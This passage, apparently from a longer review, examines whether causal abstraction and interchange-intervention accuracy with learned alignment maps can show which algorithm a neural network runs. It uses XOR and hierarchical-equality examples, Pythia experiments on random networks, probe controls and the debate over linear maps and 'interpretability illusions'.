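A small network shows how the theorem works. Its first hidden layer copies the two inputs, so $p=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and $q=\mathrm{ReLU}(b)$. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, and the network outputs yes if their sum exceeds ½. This is the difference circuit from the previous section with a copying layer in front.

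The proposed algorithm computes $v = a \text{ AND } b$ and then returns $(a \text{ OR } b) \text{ AND NOT } v$. This correctly computes XOR, because exactly one input is 1 when at least one is 1 but not both. But it describes this network poorly, because after the first layer the network uses only the difference between $p$ and $q$. That difference is 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 1), whereas $v$ is 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1).

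An unrestricted alignment map can make the algorithm fit anyway. It can re-express $(p,q)$ in two new coordinates, $c$ and $r$, where $c$ holds the value of $v$ and $r$ is a number from 0 to 3 that identifies the input. The first four rows of the table show the states that inputs produce, and the last four show the states that only an intervention can produce.

| Situation | New coordinates $(c,r)$ | Algorithm's answer | Activations $(p,q)$ | Network's answer |
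|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no | (0, 0) | no |
| Input (0, 1) | (0, 1) | yes | (0, 1) | yes |
| Input (1, 0) | (0, 2) | yes | (1, 0) | yes |
| Input (1, 1) | (1, 3) | no | (1, 1) | no |
| Input (0, 0) with $v$ set to 1 | (1, 0) | no | (2, 2) | no |
| Input (0, 1) with $v$ set to 1 | (1, 1) | no | (3, 3) | no |
| Input (1, 0) with $v$ set to 1 | (1, 2) | no | (4, 4) | no |
| Input (1, 1) with $v$ set to 0 | (0, 3) | yes | (2, 0) | yes |

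Suppose we transfer $v$ from the source (1, 1) to the base (1, 0). The source has coordinates (1, 3) and the base has coordinates (0, 2). The transfer replaces the base's 0 with the source's 1, which gives (1, 2). No input has these coordinates, because the input numbered 2 has $v=0$. The algorithm now computes (1 OR 0) AND NOT 1, which is 0, so the network should answer no.

To run the rest of the network, the experimenter has to convert (1, 2) back into activations. Real inputs don't determine where the map sends this point, except that it must avoid activations already in use. So we can pick any unused pair with $p=q$. With (4, 4), the second layer computes 0 and 0, and the network answers no. We chose the other three entries in the same way. Of the 16 combinations of base and source, ten leave $v$ unchanged and six change it, and the network gives the predicted answer in all 16.

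The algorithm's prediction was correct only because we looked it up first and chose the activations to match. We could have matched any other prediction just as easily. The network's ordinary behaviour fixes the first four rows, but the last four depend on the algorithm's rule for combining $a$, $b$ and $v$. There are $2^4 = 16$ rules that agree on the first four rows. One of them outputs yes whenever $v$ has the wrong value for the inputs, and we could make it fit too by choosing different activations in the last four rows.

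$v$ doesn't have to be $a \text{ AND } b$ either. It can be any of the 14 non-constant functions of two binary inputs, or seven if we ignore which value we call 1. Each of the seven has 16 rules, which makes 112 different algorithms with one two-valued variable that all compute XOR. Each algorithm has some map that gives it an IIA of 1 in the first layer of this network.

### The general proof

Sutter and colleagues build the map one layer at a time, from input to output. If a layer holds none of the algorithm's variables, the map leaves its activations unchanged. Otherwise, the construction resembles the XOR table, except that the table may be infinitely long.

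The general construction first labels the layer's states. A state is a set of activations that the layer can have before anyone intervenes on it, including one that results from interventions on earlier layers. There are only countably many states, because the inputs are countable and each intervention takes its values from some run. The real numbers are uncountable, so each state can have its own real number as a label. The map puts a label for the state in every coordinate, so any one coordinate identifies the whole state. In the XOR example only $r$ did this, but here the coordinate for $v$ does too, and a lookup rule converts its label into the value of $v$.

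This rule exists because the layer has lost no information. The input and the effect of any earlier interventions on the algorithm's variables can be recovered from the state, and together they determine the value of $v$ under the algorithm's rules. This holds even if the network never computes $v$ and later layers don't respond to it. The spare coordinates, which no intervention changes, also carry labels, so the information about the base remains available for variables in later layers.

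An interchange intervention creates a mixture, with the source's label in the coordinate for $v$ and the base's labels in the others. These labels determine the algorithm's answer, so the map only has to send the mixture to activations that produce that answer. By the third assumption, such activations exist. A neural network is continuous, so if it scores one answer strictly above the rest at one setting of the activations, it also does so at every setting close enough. That region contains uncountably many settings, and ordinary runs use only countably many. Each mixture can therefore get a setting that nothing else uses, which keeps the map invertible.

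The proof must still define the map on the activations that never occur in any of these experiments. Sutter and colleagues give a procedure that shuffles these leftover points so that each has exactly one partner. The resulting map can be highly irregular, since the proof requires only that it be invertible.

The fifth assumption matters only for states that are not mixtures. If the base and the source are the same input, the exchange changes nothing, so the network's ordinary answer has to be right. Every exchange between two different inputs creates a mixture, since their labels differ, and there the map can supply the right answer even if the network would normally get the base wrong. With $n$ inputs, only $n$ of the $n^2$ combinations of base and source use the same input twice, so a network that got every input wrong could still reach an IIA of $1-1/n$, or 0.999 for 1,000 inputs. That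 network would not satisfy the definition of causal abstraction, but a researcher who looked only at the score would hardly notice. This helps explain how Sutter and colleagues could train maps that scored highly on networks unable to do the task.

When the assumptions hold, a perfect IIA under an unrestricted map shows only that the network answers correctly, keeps information about its input and can be made to give any answer. These properties don't depend on which algorithm the researcher proposes, so the score isn't evidence for one over another. Philosophers have made similar arguments about whether an ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every computation.

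### Do trained networks keep all the information?

The second assumption may look the least realistic, because ReLU turns every negative number into 0 and a layer can have fewer neurons than the layer before it. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality violates the assumption, since some of its inputs produce identical activations.

For transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, the evidence points the other way. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random initial weights gives different inputs different activations at every layer, with probability 1. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) extended this result to trained models and to the activations at the prompt's last token alone.

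Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token activations as a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are smooth in a suitable sense (real-analytic), this function is either 0 for all weights or 0 only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of landing in that set. Training cannot move them into it either, because a step of gradient descent almost never maps a region with volume to one without.

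Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions, meaning pairs of prompts with the same last-token activations. They compared every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any layer of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' activations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They also reconstructed each of 100 prompts exactly from a single layer's activations at all token positions in GPT-2.

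The formal proofs don't quite cover networks that use ReLU, as von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*. Sutter and colleagues therefore checked their small hierarchical equality network directly. They ran it on 1,280,000 random inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and found no collisions.

But a network can keep information without using it. In the third layer of that small network, the closest inputs that agreed on both equalities were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest inputs that differed on at least one were about 0.015 apart, or about 45 times further. The network had pushed together inputs that are equivalent for the task, without fully merging them. Under the theorem, a difference of 0.0003 works as well as a large one, because an unrestricted map can magnify it as much as necessary.

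For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof requires more than distinct activations for distinct inputs. Interventions in earlier layers create artificial states, and later layers must keep those states distinct too. Tests on ordinary prompts don't check this. The requirement doesn't apply when all the algorithm's variables are in one layer, as in most of the experiments described so far.

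### What survives when an assumption fails

If a layer merges some inputs, the theorem no longer covers every algorithm there. In the XOR network, both second-layer neurons are 0 on (0, 0) and on (1, 1), so taking $v$ from either input has the same effect on the network. But with (1, 0) as the base, the algorithm with $v=a \text{ AND } b$ predicts yes when $v$ comes from (0, 0) and no when it comes from (1, 1). It therefore fails in the second layer, even though it fits in the first. The rival algorithm for hierarchical equality failed in the hand-built network for the same reason. An algorithm still fits if its variables can be recovered from what the layer retains. Transformers seem to discard very little, so interventions under an unrestricted map can rarely exclude an algorithm this way.

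Computers also round each activation to a limited number of digits, which undermines the argument that there are always enough unused values and makes some collisions inevitable. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 activations per token, which can form $2^{12{,}288}$ different vectors in 16-bit precision. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are more 787-token prompts than that. Some of those prompts must share their last-token activations, although their activations at earlier tokens may still differ.

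In practice, collisions appear only when rounding is severe. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they stored the weights of several models in 8 or 4 bits. Von Strauss instead rounded the activations of LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, and found no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

The construction also works with rounded activations on any test set of reasonable size that has no collisions. An experiment with 1,000 prompts has 999,000 ordered pairs of different prompts. For a single variable, the map needs 1,000 labels and at most 999,000 spare settings of the activations that give the right answers. A 16-bit number can take tens of thousands of values, and a layer contains hundreds or thousands of such numbers. Rounding therefore makes the theorem fail for infinitely many inputs, but does little to prevent the problem in an actual experiment.

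The third assumption can fail because of the softmax bottleneck. A language model turns its last hidden layer into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and it usually has many more tokens than hidden activations. Some tokens may then never get the highest score. Suppose the hidden layer were a single number $x$ and three tokens had the scores $-x$, $0$ and $x$. The second token would tie with the others at $x=0$ and score below one of them everywhere else, so no value of $x$ would give it the highest score outright.

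In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) searched seven widely used language models, including BERT and GPT-2, for unreachable tokens and found none. They checked the step from the last hidden layer to the output. For earlier layers, Nikolaou and colleagues cite a result by Jiang and Haghtalab that the building blocks of modern networks can almost always produce every possible output. Even a model with some unreachable tokens would satisfy a weaker version of the theorem. For example, if the task is to choose between two names, the construction needs only those two names to be reachable.

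The first assumption excludes tasks whose inputs are arbitrary real numbers. Strictly, it excludes the version of hierarchical equality that Sutter and colleagues used, in which each item is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. This has little practical effect, because a computer can represent only finitely many such numbers.

### Limits of the theorem

The theorem covers only input-restricted interventions because the construction controls only those. In the XOR map, $c$ is always 0 or 1 in an interchange intervention, and the table has an entry for every combination that can arise. If a researcher set $c$ to 0.9, the result would depend on how we had shuffled the leftover points. The general construction likewise determines the network's answer for only countably many states, but a researcher who can set a coordinate to any real number can reach uncountably many. Since the map need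 not be continuous, even a tiny change to a coordinate could produce completely different activations and reverse the answer. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that every algorithm would pass if researchers inserted arbitrary values, which they don't do in the usual experiments.

The proof also shows only that a map exists. Writing the map down would require knowing the activations for every input, the algorithm's answer to every possible exchange, and which activations produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. A researcher who trains a map has only a sample of inputs and uses gradient descent to search among functions of limited complexity. The proof does not imply that this search would find the map, or that a map that fits the sample would work on other inputs.

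The XOR table shows how a map could fail on a new input. We used the activations (2, 0) for "input (1, 1) with $v$ set to 0", which was safe because none of the four inputs produces them. Suppose we now allow 2 as an input value and run the network on (2, 0). The first layer copies the input, so it produces the same activations. The map then maps them to a run on (1, 1) with $v$ set to 0, although the input is different and nobody has intervened. Theorem 1 avoids such clashes by using the complete list of inputs before assigning any activations, which is impossible when training a map on a sample.

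## Do learned alignment maps fit algorithms that the network does not run?

The theorem does not show whether training can find a map that also works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training maps of varying complexity on small networks and language models. The complex maps usually scored well on interventions outside their training sample, even when the network had random weights and could not do the task.

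### Three kinds of map

Their first experiments used a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons that was more than 99% accurate on hierarchical equality. They tested the algorithm with both equalities, the left-equality algorithm and the algorithm that copies the first item, and tried three kinds of alignment map for each.

The identity map leaves the activations as they are, so each variable has to correspond to a set of neurons. A greedy search chose these sets by adding one neuron at a time. The linear map rotates or reflects the activations, as in the original version of DAS. The nonlinear map is itself a neural network, of a type built to be reversible. Each of its layers splits the activations into two halves, $u$ and $w$, and computes

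$$u' = u + F(w),\qquad w' = w + G(u'),$$

where $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. To undo the step, one computes $w = w' - G(u')$ and then $u = u' - F(w)$. The map is therefore invertible even if $F$ and $G$ are not, and a researcher can make it more complex by adding layers or widening $F$ and $G$. The main experiments used ten layers. Sutter and colleagues trained each map on 1.28 million interchange interventions and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones.

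The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, the two algorithms that use equalities scored much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, broadly as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly in all three layers.

The two kinds of map thus support different accounts of the same network. The linear maps suggest that the network computes the equalities early and no longer stores them separately by the third layer, while the nonlinear maps suggest that the equalities remain available throughout. The third layer retains enough information to recover the equalities, but a high score doesn't show whether the network stores them there in a complicated form or the map recomputes them.

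### The algorithm that no map fitted

Accuracy for the algorithm that copies the first item stayed near 50%, or chance, under all three kinds of map. By the theorem, a perfect map should exist for this algorithm too, and Sutter and colleagues attribute the failure to their reversible network being too small. That network scored no more than 55% even on the 1.28 million interventions used to train it, so the problem wasn't only a failure to generalise. When they cut the training set to 1,000 interventions, the score on that set rose above 99%, so the network could memorise a small set of answers but could not represent the function needed for the large one.

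The trained network makes that function hard to represent. To predict the effect of an exchange, the algorithm needs the exact first item from the source to compare with the second item in the base. The network only needs to represent whether items match, and the distances in the previous section showed that it clusters inputs that are equivalent for the task. The exact items remain only as small variations within these clusters.

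So researchers can still reject an algorithm using a nonlinear map of limited size, but the rejection could reflect either how the network works or just the size of map they chose.

### Networks trained to use a known algorithm

In most experiments nobody knows which algorithm the network runs, so a high score for a surprising algorithm could be a discovery or a mistake. Sutter and colleagues reduced this uncertainty by choosing an algorithm and training networks to use it. The task has six items, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for whether the first, second and third pairs match. The correct answer is yes if $a$ and $b$ are both true or $b$ and $c$ are both true.

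One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes "$a$ and $b$" and "$b$ and $c$", and returns yes if either is true. The other, And-Or, computes $b$ and "$a$ or $c$", and returns yes if both are true. They always give the same answers but can respond differently to interventions. For example, suppose only $a$ is true in the base input and only $b$ is true in the source input. Under And-Or, transferring $b$ from the source to the base changes the answer from no to yes. Under And-Or-And, both computed variables are false in both inputs, so transferring them changes nothing. If a layer stored only the two And-Or-And variables, its activations would be identical for these two inputs, so no alignment map could make And-Or fit.

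Sutter and colleagues built an algorithm into the network by reversing DAS. They assigned each of the algorithm's variables a fixed set of neurons in the second layer, and adjusted the network's weights until interchange interventions on those neurons had the effects the algorithm predicts. Then they froze the network and trained alignment maps for both algorithms.

From the second layer on, with linear maps, the algorithm each network was trained to use fitted perfectly. The other algorithm scored about 0.75 in the And-Or-And network and about 0.65 in the And-Or network. With nonlinear maps, the gap almost disappeared in the And-Or-And network, and both algorithms fitted perfectly in the And-Or network.

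This is the most direct evidence that a learned map can fit an algorithm that the network does not run. The maps passed on new interventions, the networks could do the task, and the researchers knew which algorithm they had built in. However, the training ensured only that the chosen algorithm was present, so its rival might also have been there in a nonlinear form. The nonlinear scores would be high whether or not the rival was there, so they can't rule this out.

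### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights is a cleaner test because it has not learned any algorithm for the task. On hierarchical equality, the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80% in the first layer of such a network in the best of five runs. Guessing would give about 50%. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was indirect object identification, as in the GPT-2 experiments described earlier. A typical prompt is "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the correct continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order of the names. If the giver is mentioned first, the algorithm returns the second name, and otherwise it returns the first. Transferring this variable from a sentence with the opposite order should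 therefore make the model answer "Kristi".

Sutter and colleagues intervened on the middle layer of four Pythia models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models had learned the task by the end of training. Yet models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100% under a nonlinear map before training, when their weights were random. The two smaller models could also be aligned after training, although less well than with random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions, which would make the information harder for the map to extract.

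Simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. An eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say that this pattern inclines them towards the linear representation hypothesis for this task, but that they can't formally justify the inference.

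### How the map does the computing

A random network can score perfectly because an interchange intervention uses the alignment map twice, once to read the activations and once to write them. Suppose the source sentence has the names in one order and the base sentence has them in the other.

1. The random network turns each sentence into activations. These are a scrambled version of the sentence, but they lose no information.
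2. The map reads the source's activations, works out the order of the names, and puts the result in the coordinates for the variable. It also reads the base's activations and puts the two names in the remaining coordinates.
3. After the exchange, the inverse map receives the order from the source and the names from the base. It now has everything it needs to work out the right answer.
4. The inverse map then produces activations that make the rest of the network prefer that answer.

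The random network only has to preserve information in the first step and, in the last, produce an output that depends on its activations. The map does the computation in between, which it learns from a million examples labelled with the algorithm's answers. A flexible enough map can learn the task from these labels much as any other neural network would.

The perfect score itself shows a problem, because it is possible only if the coordinates for the variable carry something from the source besides the order of the names. If they held only the order, an exchange between two sentences with the same order would change nothing, and the network would give its ordinary answer. If a random network picks the right name half the time, and half the pairs have the same order, IIA could then not exceed $0.5\times 0.5 + 0.5\times 1 = 0.75$. The extra information lets the inverse map detect that an exchange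 has taken place and correct the answer.

The same reasoning applies whenever IIA exceeds the network's accuracy on pairs that share a value of the variable, including when the map is linear. Sutter and colleagues report that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, and they take this as a sign that these maps may also have learned the task.

### What happens with new names

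In the main language-model experiments, no sentence appeared in both the training and the test set, but the same names could. Sutter and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the 410-million-parameter model with one set of names for training and another for testing. The nonlinear map now failed on the random network. On the trained network it still scored perfectly, and the linear map scored reasonably well. (The main text of the paper says only that the map fails to generalise, but the appendix shows that this is true of the random network alone.)

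The difference probably comes from the last step of the intervention. In a random network, the activations that produce "Juana" have no systematic relation to those that produce "Kristi", so the map has to learn each name separately. A trained network has later layers that can copy a name from the prompt to the output, including names that were not in the map's training data.

But memorised names can't explain all the results. In hierarchical equality each item is a list of random numbers, so the test items were nearly always new. A map that reached 80% on a random network must have learned something general about comparing items. The same is true of the maps that fitted both And-Or and And-Or-And. Testing with new names exposed a map that relied on particular words, but Sutter and colleagues did not use this test to compare rival algorithms in a network that can do the task.

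Geiger, Harding and Icard point to a different weakness. They say that Sutter and colleagues found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the right interventions, and that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first item but misleading about the experiments as a whole, in which nonlinear maps fitted most of the algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried.

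Some of the successful maps were hard to train. In a run of about 7,800 steps on the smallest random Pythia model, the loss hardly changed between about steps 4,000 and 6,000, then dropped suddenly. Anyone who stopped at step 5,000 would have reported that the algorithm didn't fit. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the 410-million-parameter model trained from different random starting points, they found no good map for one version that had learned the task. They suspect that they trained the map poorly. Both low and high scores under a nonlinear map are therefore weak evidence about whether a network runs an algorithm.

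### The earlier debate about probes

Researchers had met a similar problem with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. If a probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. A powerful probe may also succeed by learning to compute the property on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early studies obtained surprisingly high accuracy from probes on randomised networks.

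Interventions were meant to solve the first problem, because they test whether changing the information changes the output. But the second problem is worse with a flexible alignment map than with a probe. A probe only reads the activations, whereas an alignment map is also used to change them, so training can find a map whose changes produce the required output.

Sutter and colleagues list several remedies from the probing debate. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which the labels are arbitrary and a probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe does almost as well on the control task as on the real one, its success is weak evidence about the network. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) measured how accuracy changes with the complexity of the probe, instead of reporting one probe's score. Voita and Titov (2020) used description length, which penalises a probe both for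 its errors and for the amount of information needed to specify it.

None of these settled the debate, because without an agreed theory of how networks store information, researchers had no principled way to decide how powerful a probe should be. Sutter and colleagues see the same trade-off in causal abstraction. Their experiment on the 410-million-parameter model resembles an accuracy-complexity curve, and it distinguishes the trained network from the random one, which a single score under the eight-layer map does not. They also note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) had already applied the idea of control tasks to causal abstraction.

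### Random networks as a null hypothesis

The title of the paper by Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number, so some gave positive results by chance.

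Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability needs a similar check. They propose applying the same method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights. If $B$ is the number of random copies and $k$ is the number that score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{B+1}.$$

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 for the p-value to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

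One test of probes is whether their results on a trained network are statistically distinguishable from their results on random networks. In the language model BERT, probes for whether a film review was positive or negative beat guessing in every layer but failed this test in all of them. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. In a Pythia model, probes for the location of places passed in the final layers. The test therefore ruled out many apparent findings, but not all of them.

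They did not run the test on causal abstraction, but the results of Sutter and colleagues suggest what would happen. In the main name experiment, a nonlinear map scored perfectly on the random network. If it did the same on all the random copies, $k$ would equal $B$ and the p-value would be 1, so the finding would fail the test. With separate names for training and testing, the map fails on the random network, so the trained network could pass.

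Passing would still not show which algorithm the network runs. Both And-Or and And-Or-And scored close to 1 in the networks trained to use one of them, while random networks often scored just above 0.8 on the same task, so both algorithms might pass. Méloux and colleagues themselves call correcting such artefacts a very low bar, and argue that researchers should also test an explanation against meaningful alternatives.

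Work from 2026 still treats the flexibility of maps as a problem. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes a measure of how far an abstraction departs from the system it describes, but acknowledges that the measure alone can't rule out contrived maps that are complex enough to pass. It recommends giving each variable a separate part of the system and intervening on several variables at once, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Parasite Features* nevertheless recommends more expressive maps when simple ones fail, provided that researchers check for spurious pathways.

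A second kind of control keeps the trained network but scrambles the target of the search. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies this to directions in a model's activations that are supposed to encode which answer option a cue points to. One control shuffles the option labels, fits a new direction and repeats the intervention. Another uses a random direction with the same statistical distribution as the activations. Shuffling the labels gave the stricter test because it measures how much of an effect the fitting procedure can produce on its own.

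The equivalent for an alignment map would be to shuffle the values of the algorithm's variable across inputs and train a new map of the same size. In the name task, for instance, each sentence could get an arbitrary value in place of its order, and a lookup table could keep the algorithm's ordinary answers correct. A map that had to memorise those values should do badly on new sentences. And-Or would be a harder control for a network trained to use And-Or-And, because And-Or's variables follow simple rules that a map can learn, as the nonlinear maps did.

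## Does restricting the alignment map to linear functions solve the problem?

A linear alignment map can only re-express a layer's activations as weighted sums, with the same weights for every input. This removes most of the freedom that lets unrestricted maps fit almost any algorithm, and Sutter and colleagues note that the problem their theorem describes does not arise for linear maps. But networks may store some variables in ways that no linear map can isolate. A linear map can also fit an algorithm that the network doesn't run.

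### Why linear maps are harder to fool

When a variable has one coordinate, an interchange intervention under a linear map comes down to a short formula:

$$h'=h_b+\langle r,\;h_s-h_b\rangle\,w$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, and the angle brackets measure how far they differ along a direction $r$. The intervention moves the base activation along a direction $w$ by an amount proportional to that difference. If the map is a rotation, $r$ and $w$ are the same unit vector. Once training has set the directions, the same rule applies to every base and source, so the map cannot store a table of answers.

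The XOR network's first layer copies the two inputs as $p$ and $q$, and the network answers yes when $p$ and $q$ differ by more than ½. An unrestricted map gave the algorithm with $v = a \text{ AND } b$ a perfect IIA in that layer, but no linear map can. Let $t$ be the amount that an exchange adds to $p-q$ when the source's $p$ is 1 higher than the base's and their $q$ values are equal.

- Transferring $v$ from (1, 1) to (0, 1) takes $p-q$ from −1 to $t-1$. The algorithm predicts no, so $t-1$ must be within ½ of zero.
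- Transferring $v$ from (0, 0) to (1, 0) takes $p-q$ from 1 to $1-t$. The algorithm predicts yes, so $1-t$ must be more than ½ from zero.

Since $t-1$ and $1-t$ are equally far from zero, no value of $t$ works for both. Assigning both of the layer's coordinates to $v$ also fails, because the exchange would then replace the whole state, and the network would output "no" when the source is (0, 0).

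Linear maps don't exclude every rival, though. Alice's and Bob's coordinates for XOR were already linear, apart from a constant.

Another argument for restricting the map to linear functions is that a single neuron can read a variable that lies along one direction, because it starts by computing a weighted sum of the activations before it. If it would take several more layers to extract the variable, one could say that the network has the information needed to compute it but hasn't yet done so. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that neuroscientists reason similarly when they treat linearly decodable information as information that another part of the brain could easily read out. Neuroscientists also disagree about linear mappings, which some find too permissive and others too restrictive.

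The Pythia results described earlier also favour linear maps, since their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy at the name task.

Researchers have also had a lot of success with linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies of arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, game playing and syntax, all of which assume that a linear map can find the relevant variables if they are there. These successes are good evidence that linearly stored variables are common, but weaker evidence that other kinds are rare, because a search restricted to linear maps can't find any other kind.

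### Variables stored in other ways

Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, are the clearest exception. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained such networks to repeat sequences and found what they called "onion" representations, in which each symbol has its own direction and the size of its contribution along that direction encodes the symbol's position in the sequence.

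Suppose the three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then gives $1.01\,\mathbf a+0.1\,\mathbf b$, where $\mathbf a$ and $\mathbf b$ are the directions for the two symbols. The direction $\mathbf a$ carries both the first and third symbols, so an exchange along it transfers both. To change only the third symbol, one would have to identify the larger contributions and subtract them, which a linear map can't do.

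A representation can also appear nonlinear because researchers are looking for the wrong variable. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on moves from the board game Othello and tested whether it represented each piece as black or white. They reported that it represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then found a linear representation by testing whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. This variable is simpler than colour, which is an XOR-like combination of the piece's owner and whose turn it is.

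In large language models, most of the evidence concerns the shape of features. Engels and colleagues (2025) found features that no single direction can capture, such as the days of the week, which lie around a circle. Such features are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, which allows a variable to occupy more than one direction.

Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that there was no known example of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly. In 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues saw growing evidence that models' representations go beyond the linear representation hypothesis, citing new work on curved sets of activations and on how Llama models reason about cyclic concepts. A counterexample to the 2025 remark would need more than a curved set of activations. An intervention through a nonlinear map would have to succeed where linear maps of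 every size fail, and the experimenter would have to show that the map was not computing the variable itself. That would be hard to show, because nonlinear maps have fitted even random networks.

So when linear maps fail, it can be unclear whether the network doesn't use the variable or stores it in a form that linear maps can't capture. Success with a slightly more flexible map is also ambiguous, as a dispute that began in 2023 showed.

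### A direction made from two others

An exchange along a direction can change the answer as predicted only if the source and base differ along that direction and movement along it affects the output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) pointed out that a single direction can get these two properties from two unrelated parts, one causally disconnected and the other dormant. The disconnected part varies with the input but affects nothing later in the network. The dormant part stays almost constant on ordinary inputs but would change the output if it were moved.

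Their example is a network with three hidden neurons that returns its input. On input $x$ the hidden layer is $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3.$$

The input reaches the output through $h_3$. Neuron $h_1$ has no connection to the output, and $h_2$ is always 0 when the network runs normally. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, replacing the base's value of $h_3$ with the source's gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5. Replacing the base's component along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is also $2\cdot2+1=5$. Both interventions have a perfect score, although the second changes the output through $h_2$, which the network does not normally use.

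Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 on the task of identifying the right name. A transformer layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP each add their output to the residual stream, a running total that later layers take as input. Wang and colleagues (2023) had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 add information about the position of the repeated name to this stream, that heads in layers 9 to 11 use it, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes very little.

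That MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but only 768 outputs. At least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden layer therefore can't affect anything later, which leaves plenty of room for disconnected directions. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for the position of the name in the MLP and another in the residual stream. They removed from each the part that later components ignore and repeated the exchange. (For the residual stream, they counted only the three heads that do most of the work of copying the name.)

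| Activations exchanged | Average fall in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

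The preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two names, so if it falls by more than 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong one. In the residual stream, the result hardly depends on the disconnected part. In the MLP, removing a part that can't influence the output eliminates most of the effect, and exchanging the whole MLP slightly strengthens the preference for the right name.

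Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so memorised names don't explain the result. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Their explanation is that the MLP receives the name's position from the residual stream whether or not it uses that information, and that its output weights can move the stream in almost any direction. They therefore expect such directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the stream.

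They considered another interpretation, in which the MLP really contains two signals about the name's position that normally cancel out. Exchanging values along one direction would disturb the balance and reveal one of them. They thought this unlikely, because the effect doesn't depend on trained weights and because exact cancellation should be rare. But they conceded that calling one explanation an illusion requires a definition of the true one, which they didn't have.

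### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion". They argued that earlier layers can make activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation can have a large disconnected part. In their view, the examples are facts about the network's geometry that a good method should discover.

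To show that the removal test can reject a genuine representation, they applied it to $h_3$ in the three-neuron network. Removing the disconnected part of the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Exchanging values along this shorter vector with base 1 and source 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine seems to fail the test.

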